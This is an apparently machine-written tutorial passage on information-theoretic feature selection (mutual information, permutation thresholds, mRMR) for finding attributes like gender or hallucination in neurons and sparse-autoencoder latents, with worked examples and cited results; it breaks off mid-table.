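# Information-theoretic feature selection for finding protected or safety-relevant attributes in model representations

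## The problem and the quantities used to state it

Feature selection is the task of choosing, from many measured variables, a few that together predict a target well. Information-theoretic methods score candidates by how much they reduce uncertainty about the target, measured in bits. Researchers developed these methods on tabular data, in areas such as text mining and genetics, and now also apply them to trained neural networks. In a network, the variables are the numbers it computes between input and output, and the target is a property of interest, such as the gender of a person in a photograph or whether a generated answer contains an invented fact.

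### Representations, latents and attributes

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector, which is the layer's representation of the input. Each entry in the vector is loosely called a neuron. Even the small model Gemma-2-2b, an open language model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers at each layer to represent every token (a word or a piece of one), according to *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026).

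Looking for a property one neuron at a time tends to go badly. A neuron may be active for several unrelated concepts, and a concept may extend over several neurons, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to describe the same vector in more separable pieces. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for such networks, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

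h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vh + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the activation vector, and h is a longer vector of *latents*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalises differences between the reconstruction x̂ and x, the second penalises the total activity in h, and λ sets the balance between them. As a result, most latents are exactly zero on any given input. A latent "fires" when it is above zero. One SAE for Gemma-2-2b has about 16,400 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues trained others with between 4,000 and 65,000. They cite earlier work that found the most interpretable latents in SAEs where 20 to 200 latents fire at a time.

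This training uses no labels, so a latent may or may not correspond to gender or to invention, and checking requires inputs labeled for that property. The *attribute*, written A, is the property someone wants to locate. A *feature* is any single number in a representation that can be scored against A, whether it is the activation of a neuron or of a latent.

Gender in CLIP is one example of a protected attribute. The CLIP model places images and captions in one vector space, so people can search images by text. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on CLIP's image vectors and used photographs labeled male or female to find the latents that encode gender. They were concerned that a search for "burglar" in a balanced collection of faces might return one gender far more often than the other.

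Hallucination in systems that answer from supplied documents is one safety-relevant attribute. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) used answers labeled yes or no for whether they contradict the documents or go beyond them. A language model produces an activation vector at every token, but the label covers the whole answer, so they reduced each latent to one number per answer by taking its maximum over the tokens. In Llama3.1-8B, latent 22790 was among the most predictive. It fires on numbers and times that the documents do not support, such as an age of 34 in an answer whose source mentioned no age. Latent 17721 fires on wording that the source does support, so its activity counts as evidence against hallucination. GPT-5 wrote these descriptions from 24 examples of activity, so they are better read as summaries than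 as established meanings.

Someone who has located such latents can use them to monitor a model, flagging bad outputs as it produces them. Xiong and colleagues also marked the suspicious tokens in 450 answers from Llama2-7B and asked the same model to revise the answers. The share of answers that three language-model judges counted as hallucinated fell by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points. Human annotators found a larger drop, from 71% to 56%, but in a sample of only 45.

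An auditor wants to learn whether a representation carries the attribute at all, and through which features, so that a person can read the inputs on which they fire. In other cases, the goal is to remove the attribute. One of the tests in SAEBench starts with a classifier that predicts a person's profession but has also picked up gender. The experimenters set the latents most related to gender to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at predicting profession. Removal is the most demanding use of a selection method because it fails if another latent with the same information, such as a copy, stays in place, whereas a monitor can work with one good latent.

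### Four features and the bits they carry

An artificial example with four features is enough to define the quantities needed for selection. Let A be 1 when the attribute is present and 0 when it is absent, each with probability one half. Each feature is also binary, as if one recorded only whether a latent fired.

| Feature | How it relates to A | Bits about A, alone | Bits added once F1 is known |
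|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | agrees with A 90% of the time | 0.531 | 0 |
| F2 | exact copy of F1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| F3 | agrees with A 80% of the time, independently of F1 given A | 0.278 | 0.105 |
| F4 | fair coin, independent of everything else | 0 | 0 |

"Independently of F1 given A" means that, among inputs with the same value of A, knowing whether F1 is wrong does not help predict whether F3 is wrong. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) scores real latents in the same way, by the information between a latent's on-or-off state and a label with two equally likely values. Recording only whether a latent fired, and not how strongly, can lose information about A but cannot add any.

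**Entropy** measures uncertainty:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The entropy of a balanced binary attribute is 1 bit. For an attribute present in only 10% of inputs, it is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.469 bits. No feature can provide more information about an attribute A than A's entropy, so a score of 0.4 bits is 40% of the maximum for the balanced attribute and about 85% of the maximum for the rare one.

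**Mutual information** is the drop in entropy that comes from knowing a feature:

I(F;A) = H(A) − H(A|F)

The last term is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows F. Take F1. Whichever value it has, A matches it with probability 0.9, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.469 bits, as above. So I(F1;A) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. For F3 the split is 80/20, the remaining entropy is 0.722, and the information is 0.278. Going from 80% to 90% agreement nearly doubles the bits. An equivalent formula,

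I(F;A) = Σ p(f,a) log₂ [ p(f,a) / (p(f) p(a)) ]

makes it plain that the quantity is zero exactly when the feature and the attribute are statistically independent, as with F4.

Unlike correlation, mutual information can detect any kind of relation, including nonlinear ones, and it does not change when a feature is rescaled in a smooth and reversible way. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (Vergara and Estévez, 2015) lists both properties. Mutual information also does not depend on the direction of the relation, so a latent like 17721, whose activity is negatively associated with hallucination, is not scored lower for it.

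**Conditional mutual information** is what a feature adds for someone who already knows another one:

I(X;A|Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|X,Z)

Once F1 is known, F3 adds 0.105 bits of information about A, well under half of what it carries by itself. The two features have the same value on 74% of inputs (both right on 72%, both wrong on 2%). On those inputs, A equals their common value with probability 0.72/0.74, or 97.3%, which leaves 0.179 bits of uncertainty. On the other 26%, A matches F1 with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69.2%, which leaves 0.890 bits. The average is 0.74 × 0.179 + 0.26 × 0.890 = 0.364 bits, which is 0.105 less than the 0.469 bits left by F1 alone. F2 adds nothing because it is a copy of F1. Conditioning can also increase a feature's information about A, as when two features are informative only together.

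The **chain rule** ties these quantities to each other:

I(X,Z;A) = I(Z;A) + I(X;A|Z)

For F1 and F3 together this gives 0.531 + 0.105 = 0.636 bits. Counting in the other order, F3 first, gives 0.278 + 0.358, the same total. Vergara and Estévez apply the rule to a whole collection of features, split into a selected set and the rest:

I(all features; A) = I(selected; A) + I(rest; A | selected)

The data fix the left side, so anything that raises the first term on the right lowers the second by the same amount. In the example, the four features together carry 0.636 bits about the attribute. Selecting F1 and F2 captures 0.531 bits and leaves 0.105 in F3. That remainder may not matter much for monitoring, but if the goal is removal, someone could still use it to recover the attribute.

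A feature can add information about A without making the best guess of A more accurate. In the example, the best guess is wrong 10% of the time whether it uses F1 alone or F1 and F3 together, because the best guess still follows F1 when the two features differ. F3 does improve the confidence attached to each guess, which changes from 90% on every input to 97.3% on some and 69.2% on others. A monitor that raises an alarm only above 95% certainty could therefore work with the pair, but would never raise one with F1 alone. Vergara and Estévez report that the lowest achievable error is at most half of H(A) − I(F;A). This bound is loose in the example, giving 23.4% for F1 and 18.2% for the pair when the true error is 10% for both.

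### The objective, and a search that one can afford

With these definitions the problem takes one line. Given m features, an attribute A and a budget k, choose a set S of at most k features so as to

maximise I(X_S; A)

where X_S stands for the features in S taken jointly. Adding a feature never lowers this quantity, so some set that spends the whole budget is always among the best. The budget itself comes from the use. Karvonen and colleagues, for instance, focus on groups of 20 latents in their removal tests because 20 is a practical number for a person to examine by hand. The objective depends only on how features and labels occur together. Whether later layers of the network make any use of the selected features does not enter into it.

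Exhaustive search is infeasible because there are about 3.8 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 10 latents from the 16,384 in the CLIP autoencoder. A computer that scored a billion sets per second would need about 10¹⁹ years. A fast exact method is also unlikely. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2017) note in *Feature Selection* that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast in the worst case. The large number of combinations is also part of the reason to search groups of latents. Zhang and colleagues use the number of possible groups as an upper limit on how many concepts an SAE could represent exactly if each concept had its own group. They add that different groups can fire on the same set of inputs, so the true capacity may be much smaller.

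The usual method is *greedy forward selection*, which Vergara and Estévez trace to early work by Battiti. It starts with an empty set. At each step, it scores every remaining feature by how much information about A the set would carry with that feature included, then adds the best one, stopping when the set has k features. By the chain rule, the information in the enlarged set is I(X_S;A) + I(F;A|X_S). The first term is the same for every candidate, so each step picks the feature with the largest I(F;A|X_S), the most new information given the features already chosen. Choosing ten features from 16,384 latents requires computing 163,795 scores.

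For the four features with k = 2, F1 and F2 tie in the first step at 0.531 bits. If the procedure selects F1, then in the second step F3 scores 0.105 bits and F2 and F4 both score 0. The procedure therefore adds F3 and ends with 0.636 bits, the maximum for any pair.

Forward selection does not always find a good set. It never removes a feature, even if later additions make that feature redundant. Two features that are informative only together also both score zero at the first step, so the search may miss both. Vergara and Estévez describe the reverse procedure, backward elimination, which starts with all the features and removes the least informative one at each step. It can usually find better sets because it evaluates each feature alongside the others, but it takes more computation. With thousands of latents, its first step requires computing information conditional on thousands of variables.

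Forward selection has a milder form of the same problem. At the tenth step, the score is conditional on nine latents, each either on or off, which gives 512 joint patterns. With 5,000 labelled answers, each pattern has fewer than ten on average, too few to estimate reliably how often the attribute is present with the candidate on and with it off. Because latents are mostly off, many patterns would have no examples. Practical criteria replace I(F;A|X_S) with quantities that can be estimated from a few thousand labels. *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (Brown, Pocock and colleagues, 2012) gives almost two decades of these replacements a single interpretation by identifying the statistical assumptions behind each one.

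## Relevance: scoring each feature by itself

The simplest way to select features is to ignore how they relate to each other. One computes I(F;A) for every feature F and keeps the k features with the highest scores. This is greedy forward selection without updating the scores after the first step. It requires one score per feature for any k, so 16,384 for the CLIP autoencoder, about a tenth of what the greedy search for ten latents requires. Xiong and colleagues chose their hallucination latents this way. In most interpretability work, though, researchers rank features by simpler statistics, which sometimes give a very different order.

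### Other scores, and where they disagree

The most common alternative is the difference of class means, which is the average activation on inputs with the attribute minus the average on inputs without it, usually taken as an absolute value. A feature's score therefore depends on the scale of its activations. Suppose a neuron averages 10 without the attribute and 11 with it, with a standard deviation of 5 in both cases, while a latent is always 0 without the attribute and always 0.5 with it. The mean difference ranks the neuron first, by 1 to 0.5, although the latent identifies the attribute perfectly.

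The F-statistic avoids this problem by dividing the variation between the class means by the variation within the classes. AUROC avoids it by using only the order of the activations. It is the probability that a random input with the attribute has a higher activation than a random input without it, where ties count as half:

AUROC = P(X⁺ > X⁻) + ½ P(X⁺ = X⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and both 0 and 1 mean perfect separation. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rescales AUROC to a "selectivity" of 2 × |AUROC − 0.5| and uses it to look for latents that match known traits of *Heliconius* butterflies.

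All three statistics measure whether activations tend to be higher, or lower, when the attribute is present. They can miss relations of any other shape. Take a neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text, with 0 for negative, 1 for neutral and 2 for positive, and let the attribute be whether the text expresses a strong opinion. Opinionated texts are mostly at the two ends, so their distribution has two peaks:

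| Activation | Attribute absent | Attribute present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |

The average activation is 1 in both columns, so the mean difference and the F-statistic are zero. AUROC is exactly 0.5 because both distributions are symmetric around 1. But if half of the texts are opinionated, an activation of 1 means that the attribute is absent with probability 0.8, and an activation of 0 or 2 means that it is present with probability 0.8. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, as much as F3 carries in the earlier example. (The Wasserstein distance, which Bărbălau and colleagues use to rank gender latents, also responds to differences in shape.)

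Finding such a neuron helps only if the next step can use it. A logistic regression assigns one weight to the activation, and in this example the best weight is zero. Xiong and colleagues instead feed their selected latents into a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each latent and adds the results. This kind of model could assign a high probability at both ends of the scale.

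Disagreements also arise for ordinary on/off latents, and these probably matter more in practice. Suppose one latent fires on 10% of inputs with the attribute and never without it, while another fires on 55% of inputs with the attribute and 45% without. Recorded as on or off, both have a mean difference of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.55. But if half the inputs have the attribute, the rare latent carries 0.052 bits about it and the common one only 0.007. Every input that activates the rare latent has the attribute, which is useful for a monitor that should raise few false alarms. The F-statistic is also higher for the rare latent, because its activity varies less within each class.

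### Estimating relevance from labelled inputs

The mutual information between an on/off latent and an attribute can be estimated from the share of inputs on which the latent fires, counted separately for inputs with and without the attribute. This ignores any information in how strongly the latent fires. In the sentiment example, the neuron is at zero on 10% of texts without the attribute and 40% of texts with it. Recording only zero or nonzero keeps 0.091 of the 0.278 bits, because it merges neutral texts with positive ones.

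Xiong and colleagues prove that the loss is negligible under certain conditions. Let an answer have T tokens, and let p₁ and p₀ be the chance that a latent fires at any given token of a hallucinated and a faithful answer. Write Δp for their difference, p̄ for their average, and π for the share of hallucinated answers. The theorem assumes that tokens are independent given the label and that the strength of a firing does not depend on the label. If Tp̄ is also much smaller than 1, so that most answers have no firing at all, then the maximum activation over the answer carries approximately

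I ≈ [π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2)] × T(Δp)² / p̄

bits, and nearly all of it is in whether the latent fired. For a balanced label, 100 tokens, and firing rates of 0.15% and 0.05%, the formula gives 0.018 bits, which matches an exact calculation. It is less accurate when one rate is zero, where it comes out about 28% too low for a balanced label.

The condition on Tp̄ matters for long answers. If answers are 200 tokens long, a latent that fires on 2% of tokens in faithful answers and 3% in hallucinated ones will fire at least once in about 98% of faithful answers and almost all hallucinated ones. Its on/off value is then nearly constant and carries almost no information about the label, even though its per-token firing rate is 50% higher in hallucinated answers.

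Latents also stay off when they would be expected to fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those on which a latent fires, then checked how often it fired on the new ones. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. In a blind test, human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves. If the labels are balanced, a latent that never fires on harmless requests but fires on only a fifth of harmful ones carries 0.108 bits of information about whether a request is harmful. An auditor who looked only at the texts on which it fires would think it matched the attribute almost perfectly.

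Dividing a latent's activations into bins and counting the inputs in each bin keeps some of the information in firing strength. Giving exact zeros their own bin and splitting the positive values into bins with equal numbers of inputs works better than using equal-width bins, which can group most firings with the zeros. For example, if a latent is usually zero, mostly below 3 when it fires, and once reaches 40, then ten equal-width bins are each 4 wide, and almost every firing lands in the same bin as the zeros.

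Choosing the number of bins is harder. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested bins with equal numbers of data points and found that small bins overestimate mutual information while large ones underestimate it. If each bin holds one point, every bin appears to determine the label, so the estimate equals the entropy of A. If one bin holds all the points, the estimate is zero. The best size depends on the unknown shape of the distribution. In Ross's tests with 10,000 points, it was about 100 points per bin for one shape and about 600 for another.

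Ross's alternative does without bins and uses distances between neighbouring points. For each input i, one finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among inputs with the same label, where k is a small number such as 3. Then one counts how many inputs with any label are within that distance, which gives mᵢ. The estimate is

I = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(Nᵢ) + ψ(mᵢ)]

where N is the number of inputs, Nᵢ is the number that share the label of input i, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. With balanced labels and k = 3, a feature that separates the classes completely has no inputs of the other class nearby, so mᵢ is 3 and the estimate is about 1 bit. For an irrelevant feature, half of the neighbours have the other label, mᵢ is about 6, and the estimate is near zero. In Ross's tests this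 method was far more accurate than binning, except where the bin size happened to be right.

The nearest-neighbour estimator assumes that activations vary continuously, which fits neurons better than latents. If a latent is zero on 95% of inputs, most inputs have thousands of neighbours tied at distance zero, including the third-nearest, and the formula no longer works. Adding a tiny random number to each activation breaks the ties. The estimator also works on several features at once, but it needs far more data as their number grows.

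### The best of 16,384 useless latents

Even a latent unrelated to the attribute almost never scores exactly zero on a finite sample, because by chance it fires slightly more often on one class than on the other. These errors do not average out, because an estimate computed from counts cannot be negative. For an on/off latent that fires reasonably often, the score multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. With N = 1,000 labelled inputs, an unrelated latent therefore scores about 0.0007 bits on average. With ten bins instead of two, the average rises to 0.0065 bits, so comparisons between features that occupy different numbers of bins are unfair.

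However, a ranking returns the highest-scoring latent rather than an average one. Among 16,384 independent useless latents, the highest score with 1,000 inputs is typically about 0.012 bits. The latent that fires on 55% of inputs in one class and 45% in the other carries 0.007 bits, so it would usually rank below at least one latent that carries no information. With 5,000 inputs, the highest score among the useless latents falls to about 0.0024 bits.

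Shuffling the labels gives a threshold without any formula. The procedure is:

1. Assign the labels to the inputs at random, which destroys any real relation with the features.
2. Compute the score of every latent with these shuffled labels and record only the highest.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Take the value that the highest score exceeds in only 5% of the shuffles, and keep the latents whose real scores are above it.

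For independent latents and 1,000 inputs, this threshold would be about 0.016 bits. Real latents are correlated and often fire too rarely for the chi-squared approximation to hold. Shuffling the labels deals with both problems because it leaves the activations unchanged. If the inputs come in groups, such as many tokens from one document, the shuffle needs to swap labels between whole documents, or the threshold will be too low. The top latent's score tends to be too high even when the relation is real, so one should measure it again on fresh inputs.

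The threshold excludes features that score well by chance, but not features that respond to another attribute that happens to accompany A in the data. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give the example of a search for neurons that respond to politicians. The search cannot distinguish these from neurons for politics in general if all the inputs are names of people, or from neurons for people if the inputs without the attribute are random words. In their gender data, they used activations only at the surname to reduce the influence of first names. Similarly, if hallucinated answers are longer in some dataset, a latent for commas has more chances to fire in them and could easily pass the threshold.

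### Mutual information against its rivals

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the scores directly, using neurons in seven Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They assembled more than 100 yes/no attributes, including the programming language of a file, the tense of a verb, and a person's gender. For each attribute and layer, they selected between one and eight neurons and trained a *probe* on them, a classifier that predicts the attribute from activations, in this case by logistic regression. They then measured the harmonic mean of precision and recall on new data. (The usual name for this measure is the F1 score, which has nothing to do with feature F1.) These are their averages, taking the best layer in each case:

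| Selection method | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 5 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1-regularised probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probe | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

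The L1-regularised method trains one probe on all candidate neurons, with a penalty on the total size of the weights, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. The optimal method searches directly for the best set of a given size.

For a single neuron, the mean difference and the F-statistic tie for the highest score, with mutual information only 0.001 behind. The optimal method scores highest with two to five neurons, and the L1-regularised probe does with six to eight. With eight, it scores 0.020 higher than mutual information. Both methods evaluate neurons together, so their growing advantage is what one would expect if the neurons with the highest individual scores carry some of the same information. Mutual information also took about 100 times as long to compute as the mean difference, because it was estimated with Ross's nearest-neighbour method. A permutation threshold with 100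 shuffles would multiply that time by another 100.

The comparison supports only the claim that the extra computation for mutual information brings no benefit for a linear probe when the candidate neurons already differ in their means. To save computation, Gurnee and colleagues applied the other methods only to the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean difference. This step would have removed a neuron with a mean difference of zero, like the one for sentiment, before they computed mutual information. Even if the neuron had been kept, the logistic regression that followed could not have used it. The optimal method was also at a disadvantage, because it had only 50 candidate neurons and a 60-second limit, which it often reached.

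Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, used mutual information to look for signs of hallucination before a model starts to answer. They had Llama2-7B respond to queries from 15 kinds of task, and labelled a response only when three automatic measures of its quality agreed. For dialogue, question answering and translation, they selected the eight last-layer neurons whose activations at the query's final token had the highest mutual information with the label. In plots, these neurons partly separate queries that led to hallucination from those that did not, and Ji, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that individual neurons can predict hallucination.

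The plots are weak evidence for this. The best eight of that layer's 4,096 neurons would show some separation by chance, so a permutation threshold or a test on new queries is needed. The paper's main result, an average accuracy of 84.32% at predicting hallucination, comes from a small neural network that reads the whole activation vector, not from the eight neurons. Even that predictor did not transfer well between tasks. After training on translation, it was right on only 37.5% of question-answering queries, which is worse than random guessing. A ranking of neurons from one task could be similarly unreliable on another.

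### Sparse probing in 2025 and 2026

The mean difference has become the usual way to select latents for sparse probing, in which a probe may use only a few features. Karvonen and colleagues adopted it for SAEBench because Gurnee and colleagues had found it about as good as more complex methods. The SAEBench test has 35 classification tasks from five datasets, with 4,000 training examples each. It averages each latent over the tokens of a text, which gave slightly higher accuracy than taking the maximum. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which proposes a new type of SAE, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) also select latents by mean difference.

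The justification is weaker than this agreement suggests. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons, which are almost never exactly zero, and had already filtered them by mean difference. Latents are mostly zero and differ greatly in how often they fire. Under these conditions the mean difference and mutual information can diverge, as with the two latents that fire on 10% and 55% of inputs with the attribute.

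In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured how much these probing scores vary when only the random seed changes. On one SAE with about 65,000 latents, the standard SAEBench test gave an average accuracy of 72.2% with one latent and 85.2% with five, so a single latent rarely captures all the information that a few provide. With one latent, a difference between two runs is reliable only if it is at least 3.5 percentage points. A newer version of the test, which follows *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), lowers this threshold to 0.4 points. It uses 113 datasets and a probe whose L1 penalty is set by cross-validation. Chanin found it the most reliable of the tests he examined, although it still separated variants of the same kind of SAE poorly.

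A single latent can be a mediocre detector even when the attribute corresponds to a clean direction in the representation. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so researchers can check whether an SAE recovers them. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the full activation vectors reached 0.974. An auditor who only wants to know whether the attribute is present therefore loses accuracy by using a single latent, but gets a feature that a person can inspect.

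Mutual information is still used for detection with several latents. Xiong and colleagues' hallucination detector reached an AUROC of 0.841 on Llama2-7B answers in RAGTruth, a human-labeled dataset, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method they tested. With Llama2-13B on a second dataset, the margin was much smaller, 0.857 to 0.842. These results are for the whole system, including the SAE and the additive model, so they do not show how much the ranking contributed.

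### When the second feature repeats the first

Gadgil and colleagues provide a real example of what happens when a ranking ignores overlap. They combined eight SAEs in two ways. In "naive bagging", the SAEs differ only in their random starting weights, so they often learn similar latents. In "boosting", each SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. The researchers trained a probe on the one latent with the largest mean difference, and then on the top two:

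| Task | Bagging, 1 latent | Bagging, 2 latents | Boosting, 1 latent | Boosting, 2 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 63.1% | 65.5% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Programming language | 71.5% | 71.8% | 68.2% | 72.5% |
| News topic | 74.2% | 76.5% | 75.9% | 80.3% |
| Language of a document | 94.3% | 94.3% | 92.0% | 96.3% |

The second latent adds 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points with boosting, but at most 2.4 with bagging, which gains nothing for the language of a document. The confidence intervals are wide, up to about 4 points either way, so the individual differences are uncertain. However, the second latent adds more with boosting in all four tasks, and the authors warn that bagging can produce redundant features.

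In the four-feature example, which is the extreme case, a ranking with a budget of two features selects F1 and its copy F2. This pair captures 0.531 bits, instead of the 0.636 available from F1 and F3. A larger budget might not help, because any further copies of F1 would also rank above F3.

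## Redundancy and the mRMR criterion

To keep a copy such as F2 out of the set, we can lower each candidate's score by the information it shares with the features already selected. However, much of the overlap in neural networks involves features that are not copies of each other.

### Why learned features overlap

Neurons selected for predicting an attribute tend to be strongly correlated with neurons that were not selected. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) selected 22 neurons that predict hallucination in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, across three datasets of trivia, biomedical and web-search questions. Of these, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one of the roughly 348,000 other neurons, and the strongest correlation was 0.973.

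Part of this may come from the activity measure, which divides each neuron's contribution by the size of its layer's total output. A change in that total therefore shifts the measured activity of every neuron in the layer at once.

Hallucination probably explains little of the correlation. If two features are related only through a binary attribute, their correlation is the product of their separate correlations with that attribute. For F1 and F3, this is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For the product to exceed 0.7, both neurons would need a correlation with hallucination above 0.7. On the web questions, each of the four selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one other neuron, but together the four predicted hallucination with an AUROC of only 0.628 (0.702 in another run). These neurons must therefore also vary together among hallucinated answers, among faithful ones, or both.

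SAE latents overlap because of how SAEs are trained. A larger SAE can often reduce its loss by replacing one general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, instead of a latent for harmful requests, it may have one for weapons and another for fraud.

In *feature absorption*, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. Suppose one latent fires on harmful requests in general and another on requests about explosives. A request about explosives then activates both, and both add to the sparsity penalty. If the explosives latent also writes the general "harmful" direction into the reconstruction, the general latent can stay off without making the reconstruction less accurate, and the penalty falls. Training therefore favours a general latent that fires on harmful requests except those about explosives. Such exceptions may be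 one reason why latents in the sensitivity tests by Tian, Tian and Hu stayed off on texts that seemed to fit them.

In their pure form, splitting and absorption produce latents that divide the inputs between them. When one fires the other does not, so they are not copies of each other.

### From Battiti's penalty to mRMR

Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, wanted a score that never involves more than two variables at once. An efficient estimator of the time needed millions of samples once there were more than three or four features. His score for a candidate F, given the selected set S, is:

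score(F) = I(F;A) − β Σ I(F;s), summed over every s in S

The first term is relevance, and the second is a penalty for information shared with the features already selected. With β = 0, the method ranks features by relevance alone. Battiti found values of β between 0.5 and 1 appropriate for many tasks. He also warned that adding up pairwise terms is a heuristic that has to be tested on each problem.

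The penalty grows with the set, while relevance can never exceed the entropy of the attribute. In 2005 Peng, Long and Ding published minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance (mRMR), which subtracts an average, as Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *A Feature Selection Algorithm Based on Equal Interval Division and Minimal-Redundancy–Maximal-Relevance*, also describe it:

score(F) = I(F;A) − (1/|S|) Σ I(F;s), summed over every s in S

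Here |S| is the number of features selected so far. This is Battiti's score with β equal to 1 for the second pick, 1/2 for the third, and so on. The procedure is:

1. Compute the relevance I(F;A) of every feature and select the highest. Give every other feature a running total of zero.
2. For each remaining feature, compute the information it shares with the feature selected last, and add it to that feature's total.
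3. Divide each total by the number of selected features and subtract the result from the relevance.
4. Select the feature with the highest score. Return to step 2 until the set has k features.

Because of the running totals, no pair has to be computed twice. Choosing ten of 16,384 latents takes 163,795 mutual information estimates, whereas computing the overlap of every possible pair would take about 134 million. The exact greedy search also needs 163,795 scores, but each mRMR estimate involves only two variables, so for on/off latents it needs a table with four cells instead of hundreds. With very large feature sets, one can screen first. Zhang, Ding and Li did this for gene expression data, using ReliefF to find candidate genes and applying mRMR only to those.

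For the second pick in the four-feature example, with F1 selected, the scores are:

| Candidate | Relevance | Shared with F1 | mRMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.531 | 1 | −0.469 |
| F3 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.105 |
| F4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 and F2 are balanced binary features that determine each other, so they share a full bit of information. mRMR selects F3, which gives the best possible pair.

The penalty requires no labels, so even if only a few thousand answers are labelled, anyone with the model can estimate the overlaps from activations on far more text of the same kind. The extra text helps because overlap estimates can have larger errors than relevance estimates. For two unrelated neurons whose activations are each divided into ten bins, the overlap estimated from 1,000 inputs averages about 0.058 bits instead of zero, an error nine times the corresponding one for relevance to a binary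 attribute. Battiti points out that an error of the same size for every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged, but the errors differ between latents that occupy different numbers of bins.

Neither summing nor averaging works well when many features are selected. Suppose the data contain many features like F3, each agreeing with A 80% of the time and all independent of each other given A. mRMR selects F1 and then four of these. For the sixth pick, F2, the exact copy of F1, shares 1 bit with F1 but only 0.173 bits with each of the other four, so its average overlap is 0.339 and its score is 0.192. A fifth feature like F3 scores only 0.167, so mRMR adds F2 even though it carries no new information.

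Battiti's sum would never choose the copy here, but it eventually selects F4, the fair coin. With β = 1, this happens at the fourth pick, because every useful candidate has a negative score by then. With β = 0.5, it happens at the seventh pick.

Estévez, Tesmer and colleagues (2009), in *Normalized Mutual Information Feature Selection*, keep the average but normalise each overlap term, and report better results than Battiti's method and mRMR on several artificial and benchmark datasets. The usual normalisation divides by the smaller of the two features' entropies, so a feature and its copy always have an overlap of 1. This could be a problem for latents that rarely fire. A latent that fires on 1% of inputs has an entropy of 0.081 bits, and its relevance can't exceed that, so an average normalised overlap of 0.1 would make its score negative.

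### Correlated features that still add information

Li and colleagues introduce redundancy with a picture of two features, where the second is redundant given the first because the two are strongly correlated. That is true in their picture, but it is not a safe rule. F3 has a correlation of 0.48 with F1 and still adds 0.105 bits. The exact amount that a candidate F adds to one selected feature s is:

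I(F;A|s) = I(F;A) − I(F;s) + I(F;s|A)

The first two terms on the right are the mRMR score when s is the only selected feature. mRMR leaves out the third term, which is the dependence between the two features among inputs with the same value of A. This term is never negative, so at the second pick the mRMR score never overestimates what a candidate adds, but it can underestimate it. For F1 and F3 the term is zero by construction, which is why mRMR gives the exact value.

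In other cases it can be the largest of the three terms. This table compares five candidates, each with one feature already selected. The attribute is present in half of the inputs, and values are in bits and rounded.

| Candidate | Already selected | Relevance | Shared | mRMR score | Within-class dependence | Really added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3 | F1 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
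| F2 | F1 | 0.531 | 1 | −0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
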